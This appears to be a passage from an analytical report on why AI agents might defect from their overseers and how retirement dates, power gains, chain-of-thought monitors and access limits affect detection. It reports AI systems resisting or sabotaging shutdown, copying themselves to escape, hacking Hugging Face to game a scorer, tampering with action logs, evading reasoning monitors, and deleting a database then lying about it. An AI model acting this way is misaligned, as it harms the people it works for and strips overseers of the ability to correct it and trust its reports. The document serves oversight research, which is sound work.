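Misconduct also did not rise with capability, which the researchers measured by how much profit each model made when it ran a business without competitors. Stronger agents did not single out weaker ones either. The rank correlation between capability and misconduct was −0.07, but with only 12 models in this comparison, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The models also differed in training, so this comparison, like the one between Astra and Sol, can't isolate the effect of power.

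An agent with low stock is in a weak position because it depends on its rivals for supplies. The power explanation predicts less misconduct in that position, but misconduct was more common, although a struggling agent may just check fewer facts. The result is also fragile. When the researchers replaced the AI judge with models from two other developers, the odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and neither figure was clearly different from 1. The effect of the other agent's conduct persisted in every check.

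Most of these emails should not be called defection, because the agents sent them to competitors, not overseers, and many may have been errors. Among the 218 flagged cases that had summaries of the agents' reasoning, the summaries confirmed bad intent in only 33, and in none of the 131 false claims. But they also showed knowing misrepresentation in 69 emails that the judge had not flagged. Agents also made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked against their bank records. In 73 percent of these cases, they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day, which is consistent with either carelessness or deceit.

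The judge also missed many misaligned emails, catching 57 percent of those in a test set of 50 emails labelled by one researcher. Li and colleagues stress that their results are associations from one setting in which AIs dealt only with other AIs, and they make no causal claims.

Even so, their method would suit a real incident log. They measured each condition before the email it might explain, compared agents with their own earlier behaviour, and repeated the analysis with different judges. Overseers who had recorded only dates and capability would have missed the two conditions linked to more misconduct, so a log should also record the state of the work and whom the agent was dealing with.

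### Reading a model's reasoning

Dates can show that incidents followed a retirement notice, but not that the notice was the reason. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and overseers can search it for mentions of retirement, new access or the odds of being stopped.

Most such mentions will be innocent, since agents have good reason to track deadlines, budgets and permissions. Suppose a model handles a million sessions and plans to defect in ten of them. A monitor that catches seven of the ten, and wrongly flags one ordinary session in 1,000, will produce about 1,007 flags, of which fewer than one in 100 will be correct. Overseers could start with the flagged sessions in which the agent also took an action outside its task.

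Finding a written plan in a model's reasoning is much stronger evidence than finding none, and finding none has become less reassuring. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. These findings come largely from adversarial tests of this kind, and OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text.

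Astra's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. This means that Astra's reasoning would reveal less when it misbehaved, not that it misbehaves more often.

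Trends in the number of flags are harder to interpret when a monitor's catch rate differs between models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and its other alignment evaluations also found one, although AISI's supply-chain tests did not. But if a monitor that relied on written reasoning caught 70 percent of Sol's misconduct and 35 percent of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. Developers can measure a monitor's catch rate by regularly giving it sessions with known misconduct, and then adjust the number of flags to account for it. They should also separately count flags that depend only on actions.

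Losing information from an AI's written reasoning matters most when the AI is silently waiting to defect, because that reasoning may be the only place where its plan could show. If overseers can learn less from the reasoning, they can also infer less from a long record without flags.

Chain-of-thought monitoring could weaken further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass their work through the same layers more than once, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI concluded that developers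 need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

### A third cause: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included their full written reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

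The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

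The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. They could already work out the data they were supposed to retrieve, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped files at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

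METR classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60 of them. About 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Twenty-one mentioned helping their peers. Agents could have several motives.

Neither explanation of defection describes this well. The impossible task had cut *c*, the gain from following the rules, almost to zero. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, but they were not trying to outlast a retirement or free themselves from their overseers. Overseers who tracked only end dates and leverage would have missed the drop in *c*.

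On July 11, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. This access helped determine when agents joined, because it made the attack more promising, but their reasoning shows that they wanted it for the sake of their scores. Without that reasoning, the timing in an incident log would make this look like a clear case of power-driven defection.

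Another part of the record looks horizon-driven. Agents near the end of their computing budgets carried out many of the riskiest experiments, some of which ended the agents' runs. The horizon explanation would predict this, since these agents had less to lose. But other agents had recruited them because their budgets were low, which would produce this pattern whatever the volunteers' motives. One agent agreed to such an experiment with a very large budget remaining. It had reasoned that its task was probably already lost, so poor prospects mattered more in its case than a lack of time.

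The number of agents running also affects incident counts. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. On a chart of incidents per day, this drop in the number of agents would look like a sudden improvement in conduct.

The most useful warning sign was an earlier case of the same behaviour. By June 26, agents had gained administrator access to the shared server and were using it to leave messages. Their activity caused an outage on July 4, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the server on July 6 and approved new experiments the next day. By the evening of July 8, agents had set up new message boards. A log of near misses would have included the earlier case, and no one would have needed a theory about retirement or power to recognise it as a warning.

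The incident also supports monitoring agents' written reasoning, at least for these models. The agents often wrote that their actions were unauthorised, and they showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. However, at least 20 percent expressed interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained altered entries, all of which METR judged to be small tests. Developers should therefore keep records of agents' actions out of the agents' reach and check them against the logs of the systems the agents used.

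METR had only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably, and METR can't rule out that they misled the investigators. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the agents could have had a deeper motive that they never wrote down. Still, almost every agent in the sample gave the same reason, and it fits their task.

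### Sorting a list of indicators

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes seven indicators for overseers to watch. Its method comes from Cold War intelligence agencies, which used it to anticipate attacks. An *indicator* is a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and an *indication* is a documented case of that behaviour. The report does not divide the indicators by cause, but they can be sorted roughly by the two explanations.

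| Indicator | What overseers might see | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Resistance to shutdown, correction or replacement | Chiefly horizon-driven |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections, data leaving the system | Chiefly power-driven |
| Manipulation | Exploitation of vulnerable users or operators, sometimes to gain access | Chiefly power-driven |
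| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, or invented justifications | Either |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different users | Either |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Success in training, but harmful results in new situations | Neither |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual decline in truthfulness or in compliance with safety rules | Neither |

In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns the wrong goal from training and pursues it competently. Such a model may have no plan to wait for anything, so it can fail whenever it meets an unfamiliar task. Drift, a slow decline in an agent's conduct, could be mistaken for power-driven defection because the agent's access often widens over the same months.

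The other rows describe only tendencies. A power-driven AI would also resist shutdown, since it needs to last until it is strong enough, and an AI facing retirement might seize computing power to survive. None of the seven definitions covers how soon the behaviour followed a retirement notice or a gain in access. Overseers who adopted the list would have to add those dates themselves.

Some documented cases have labels that can mislead readers about the cause. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and they class this as self-preservation. But the models disabled the mechanism to continue their task, and clearer instructions to put shutdown first reduced the sabotage. Pursuit of the assigned task explains much of the behaviour, as it does in the tests by Biyani and colleagues.

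In another case, from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The report finds signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behavior. It mentions no approaching end date or new power, and an agent trying to make a failed task look successful might have done the same.

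The report also proposes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental failure of control. Level 4 includes cases in which three or more indicators appear together. The Hugging Face incident would probably reach level 4, since the agents took credentials, tampered with records and coordinated to gain access. But the level measures how serious an incident is, not what caused it. Overseers who classified this incident as resource acquisition might respond by restricting access. That would make another attack harder, but agents given impossible tasks would still have a reason to cheat.

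## Wrong assumptions that leave overseers blind

Overseers have limited time, so they will look hardest for the signs predicted by their explanation of why an AI would defect. If that explanation is wrong, they may see no signs before the AI defects, or misread the ones they see. The resulting harm depends on what is driving the AI and how powerful it is when it acts.

### What each group of overseers would see

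The table's rows give the true cause, and its columns give what overseers watch. "In time" means early enough to restrict the AI before it does serious harm. Overseers in the last column have no theory about the cause and review anything odd. The entries are only likely outcomes, since an AI that can wait silently might show none of these signs.

| True cause | Calendar | Capability and access | Demands | Nothing specific |
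|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Small defections after a retirement notice or just before the date. In time, unless the AI waits for its last session. | No change before the attempt. Too late to prevent it, but a weak AI usually fails. | A sudden plea or threat soon after the notice. In time, if the AI thinks it safe to ask. | An odd incident with no obvious cause. Too late to prevent it, but a weak AI usually fails. |
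| Power | Quiet retirements, then a defection on an ordinary day. Too late. | Rising skill and wider access, perhaps for months. In time, if overseers act despite the AI's good conduct. | One late jump once power levels off, or nothing. Seldom in time. | Good conduct until the defection. Too late. |
| Both | Trouble soon after a notice, from a stronger AI than overseers expect. Possibly in time. | High leverage well before the attempt, but no clue to its date. In time, if overseers restrict access before announcing the retirement. | One large demand soon after the notice. Little time to respond. | Good conduct until the notice, then a serious attempt. Probably too late. |
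| Neither | Incidents on no particular date. Seldom in time. | Attempts to gain access that look power-driven. In time to limit the harm, but the cause remains. | Ordinary requests for help, or none. In time, if the requests reveal the real problem. | Near misses of the same kind. In time, if overseers follow them up. |

Little published evidence covers cases in which both causes operate. Zhang and colleagues gave each AM-Bench scenario a single kind of threat and left combinations to later work. In practice, retiring an AI could threaten its survival, its tools and its computing power at the same time.

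The last row includes cases like the Hugging Face attack, where agents had impossible tasks. It may also include some behaviour from a follow-up to the blackmail experiments by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in which simulations showed AI agents covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next. None of these acts obviously requires an approaching end date or a gain in power. Overseers with no theory do best in this row, which is a good reason for all overseers to keep some general monitoring, whichever explanation they favour.

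### Quiet retirements and a patient AI

Suppose overseers believe that AIs defect because their time is running out. They examine each model closely before it retires and grow more confident each time they find nothing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public page of model end dates, lists 20 retired model versions as of early December 2026. Even if all 20 had behaved perfectly up to the end, the true rate of defection before retirement could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

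That figure assumes the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is unlikely. Under the decision rule, with the usual numbers, an AI in its last period defects only if its chance of success is above 0.01. A misaligned model with a chance of 0.005 would retire quietly, so all 20 earlier models could have been misaligned but too weak to gain anything by defecting.

Meanwhile, the current model may be gaining power when no scheduled date is near. Anthropic lists September 22, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 5.5, so overseers who watched only the calendar would have little reason to examine it closely before the summer of 2027. If each period in the growth example lasted two weeks, the AI in that example would cooperate for 48 weeks, while *p* rose from 0.10 to 0.40, before it defected.

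If overseers mistake quiet retirements for proof that their training works, they may also give the next model access they had denied to earlier ones. That access would add to the leverage that a power-driven AI is waiting for.

### A weak AI about to be replaced

Overseers who monitor only capability can miss a defection caused by a shorter horizon. Suppose they set an alarm at *p* = 0.20 and the AI is at 0.10. A retirement notice that cuts its survival chance to 0.80 is enough to make it defect, but the alarm doesn't go off because the AI's skill and access haven't changed.

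Current guidance to developers leans towards this mistake. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report on a model's means, motive and opportunity. Its main indicators of AI misbehaviour include capability tests, decoy situations that tempt the model, logs of past misbehaviour, and the model's permissions, but none covers retirement or replacement. It also advises a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would not cover an old model about to be retired or replaced.

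The reporting schedule could also miss a model's retirement. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A company could therefore announce and complete a retirement between two quarterly reports.

This gap matters most for models that companies use internally. As Delaney and colleagues point out, such models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests and model weights (a trained model's parameters). Companies may never release some of these models, which would leave outsiders with no public end date to watch. A weak model with this access might fail to escape but still damage a safety test or the training of its successor.

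Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of retirement would only partly fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model showed that it recognized the threat, saw the opportunity, knew misconduct would be wrong, and had a justification for its choice. Models could misbehave without showing all four. In the researchers' view, showing all four points to bad values, while showing fewer may mean that the model did not understand the situation or that its written reasoning left out what influenced it.

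### Comparing the damage

In these examples, the AI that reacts to its replacement has a 0.10 chance of success and the AI that waited for power has a 0.40 chance. If success would be equally harmful in both cases, missing the patient AI leads to four times as much expected harm per attempt. Most of the weak AI's attempts would fail, and overseers could learn from those failures what they had overlooked, but the patient AI would give them far fewer such chances.

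*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates how a weak AI might fail. Researchers ran AI agents as a service on a cluster of computers and persistently threatened them with termination. Qwen-2.5-72B copied itself in 80 percent of runs and Mistral Small 3.1 in all of them, but neither ever completed the escape the task required. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 20 percent of runs. It also made more than three copies of itself in 80 percent, which overseers could easily have noticed. The researchers had told the agents to keep the service available, so this was not defection. Newer models may also be much better at escaping.

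The balance changes if replacements are frequent and overseers ignore the failures. Five independent attempts at *p* = 0.10 have a 41 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt at *p* = 0.40. Overseers who dismissed four clumsy escape attempts would have lost most of the advantage of facing a weak AI.

An AI's chance of success also depends on what it attempts. One that couldn't take over might still copy itself to an outside server. The copy would have no retirement date, and it could gather power where its former overseers couldn't see it. A weak AI that escapes could therefore become the patient, power-driven kind that is harder to stop.

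Even so, overlooking the patient AI is probably the worse mistake. Overseers can limit the damage from weak AIs by investigating every failed attempt and securing models before retiring them, even if they don't know why the attempts happen. They have no comparable way to recover from a first attempt that succeeds.

### How longer lifetimes remove a warning

One remedy for horizon-driven defection is to let AIs run for longer, which gives them more to lose. With *c* at 1, *W* at 100 and a constant *p*, raising *s* from 0.95 to 0.98 increases the number of further periods the AI expects from about 20 to about 50, and raises the *p* at which the AI defects from 0.20 to 0.50. An AI just past the threshold would then succeed about half the time, instead of about one time in five.

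The value of this trade depends on whether *p* can grow while the AI waits. Suppose 100 misaligned AIs have fixed chances of success, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At *s* = 0.95, 80 of them act, 48 succeed and 32 fail. At *s* = 0.98, only 50 act, about 38 succeed and 12 fail. Overseers lose most of the failed attempts that would have warned them, but they also face fewer successful defections.

Now suppose every AI starts at *p* = 0.10 and gains 0.01 each period, but never expects the next gain and so never waits for it. At *s* = 0.95, about 57 of 100 survive long enough to pass the threshold and act, and 12 succeed. At *s* = 0.98, about 44 act, and 22 succeed. With longer lifetimes, failures fall by roughly half and successes nearly double.

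Longer lifetimes might also prevent defection. At *s* = 0.99, the threshold reaches *p* = 1.00, so none of these AIs would act. Saklakov's model supports this. With a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step lowers the highest cost at which confrontation is worthwhile for the AI from about 49*r* to 8*r*. At 0.01 percent, confrontation is not worthwhile even at zero cost. Saklakov also shows that a peaceful equilibrium can exist if the AI would be worse off confronting humans, because they then have no need to shut it down. A low risk of shutdown could therefore sustain itself, provided both sides know each other's incentives.

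The reply is weaker for an ambitious AI. If *W* were 1,000 instead of 100, the AI would act at *s* = 0.99 once *p* passed 0.10. Saklakov's model also assumes guaranteed success, so it can't represent an AI that uses the extra time to improve its odds. Developers who lengthen lifetimes therefore need to keep leverage low throughout the longer period, and they should expect fewer failed attempts from which they could learn that they haven't.

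### Anthropic's retirement commitments

Anthropic has adopted a policy aimed partly at the horizon problem. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model due for retirement and record its preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them.

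The statement lists shutdown avoidance as a safety risk. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but took misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other option. Its concern about the successor's values fits the earlier analysis of *q*, although a model's behaviour in such tests is weak evidence of its goals.

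Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paid users can still talk to it and that others can request API access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after it asked for somewhere to share its reflections. The company has not promised the same to every model or extended service lives in general. Opus 3 served for about 22 months, while Opus 4.1, going by the date in its name, served for 12.

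These commitments address the end-date cause, but preserved weights alone do little to change *s*, because a stored model can't act. As with a successor, an AI at *p* = 0.10 would need to believe there was about a 0.90 chance that its developer would revive it with its goals intact and the ability to act. The promise could matter much more to an AI that mainly wanted to avoid being erased. An interview might also give an AI a safe way to ask for something, which the models in the blackmail tests lacked.

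If the policy works, overseers will see fewer small defections before retirement, so the calendar sign will weaken. They might then struggle to distinguish an AI that no longer minds retirement from one that has learned to hide its objections. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) reports that newer Claude models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones, according to data from the research lab Anima Labs. Starlight suspects that the models have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A simpler possibility is that training changed what they say. Anthropic sees training models to relate to retirement more positively as part of the solution.

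The interviews may make demands easier to detect. Anthropic developed a standard protocol after a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was generally neutral about its own retirement but asked for more consistent interviews and more support for users. Asking every model the same questions would let overseers compare their requests. But overseers can't tell from one interview at retirement whether a model's demands have grown, so they would need to repeat the questions every few months while the model was in service. Anthropic also warns that context and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers, so overseers would need to interpret them carefully.

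### Hiding the end date

Developers could instead conceal retirement dates from their models. This also addresses the end-date cause, but its effect depends on the AI's strength. Suppose each period is a month. An AI that is sure to survive until a known date waits until its last month, then defects if *p* is above 0.01. If the developer hides the date and the AI thinks models last 14 months on average, with the same risk of retirement every month, *s* is about 0.93 and the threshold for *p* is 0.14.

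Hiding the retirement date stops a weaker AI (*p* = 0.10) from defecting in its last month, but it leads a stronger one (*p* = 0.20) to defect at once instead of waiting until its last month. It also removes the pattern overseers were looking for, because the remaining defections no longer cluster around retirements.

Hiding a model's retirement date would be difficult. Anthropic publishes retirement dates, emails customers of models due to retire, and recommends replacements. A model with web access could find all of this. If it learned a date that its overseers thought was hidden, they would not know when to watch it. Lying about the date would also give AIs a reason to distrust any deal that depends on a developer's word.

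### Limiting access

Limits on access address the power cause directly by keeping *p* low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers sandboxes, classifiers that block certain actions, and security for model weights. These measures also help against horizon-driven defection, but overseers may need much tighter limits near retirement. If limits reduce *p* from 0.25 to 0.15, the AI cooperates at *s* = 0.95. When a retirement notice cuts *s* to 0.80, the threshold for *p* falls to 0.05, and the same AI defects despite the limits.

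Defection that follows gains in power becomes a weaker sign when overseers grant access less often, because they have fewer dates to compare with incidents. An AI that can see a barrier may also never test it, leaving no record of a blocked attempt. Its aims would be unchanged, so its good conduct would be little evidence of what it would do if the barrier were removed. Overseers could make this sign more useful again by giving a few copies slightly wider access at random, as in the honest tests of small amounts of power described earlier.

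Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions. On three of those occasions, models hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Overseers who calculated *p* from the permissions they thought they had granted would have underestimated it throughout.

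### Is it worst to expect a warning?

Some would say the most dangerous assumption is that a misaligned AI will make demands or fail early, because overseers then treat silence as evidence of safety. For example, overseers might start with a 10 percent estimate that an AI is misaligned and believe that 90 percent of misaligned AIs would give a warning within a year. After a year without warnings, their estimate would fall to 1.1 percent. If only 20 percent of misaligned AIs would give a warning in that time, the estimate should fall only to 8.2 percent, which is about seven times higher.

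Overseers who expect defection near a model's retirement can be wrongly reassured when models retire without incident, but they get new evidence only at each retirement. Overseers who expect demands or slips can be reassured by every ordinary session, so they may become overconfident much faster.

But a lack of warning signs is evidence against misalignment if misaligned AIs are bad at hiding. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so experience with earlier models is evidence against severe misalignment that would appear across many situations. It acknowledges that covert capabilities could be stronger than it believes and that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

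*Anthropic Risk Report* replies that misalignment might appear only when an AI has enough leverage to gain a lot. Earlier models without that leverage would then have shown no sign of it. Their record of good behavior is still evidence that they are not the kind of AI that misbehaves at low *p*, but overseers should not rely on it when deciding whether to grant an AI much more power.

An absence of warning signs can also become less reassuring over time. In a scenario that Westover and Khandelwal co-wrote for Redwood Research's blog, AI agents drift into misalignment as their memories grow, and developers repeatedly correct the ones they detect. As in the earlier retraining example, hidden misalignment becomes more common, and better detectors only slow its spread.

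Treating silence as a sign of danger would also be a mistake. An aligned AI is at least as likely to stay silent as a misaligned one, so a quiet year never justifies raising the estimate above 10 percent. Overseers who grew more suspicious with every clean report could never learn that an AI was safe.

Expecting a warning is therefore the worst error only if overseers give AIs more power for staying silent. A false sense of safety does limited damage if overseers listen for demands but keep access fixed. But widening access after each quarter without demands raises *p* for the AIs patient enough to stay silent. Overseers can guard against this by recording before each quarter what share of misaligned AIs they expect to stay silent, and by requiring evidence other than good behaviour before they extend access.
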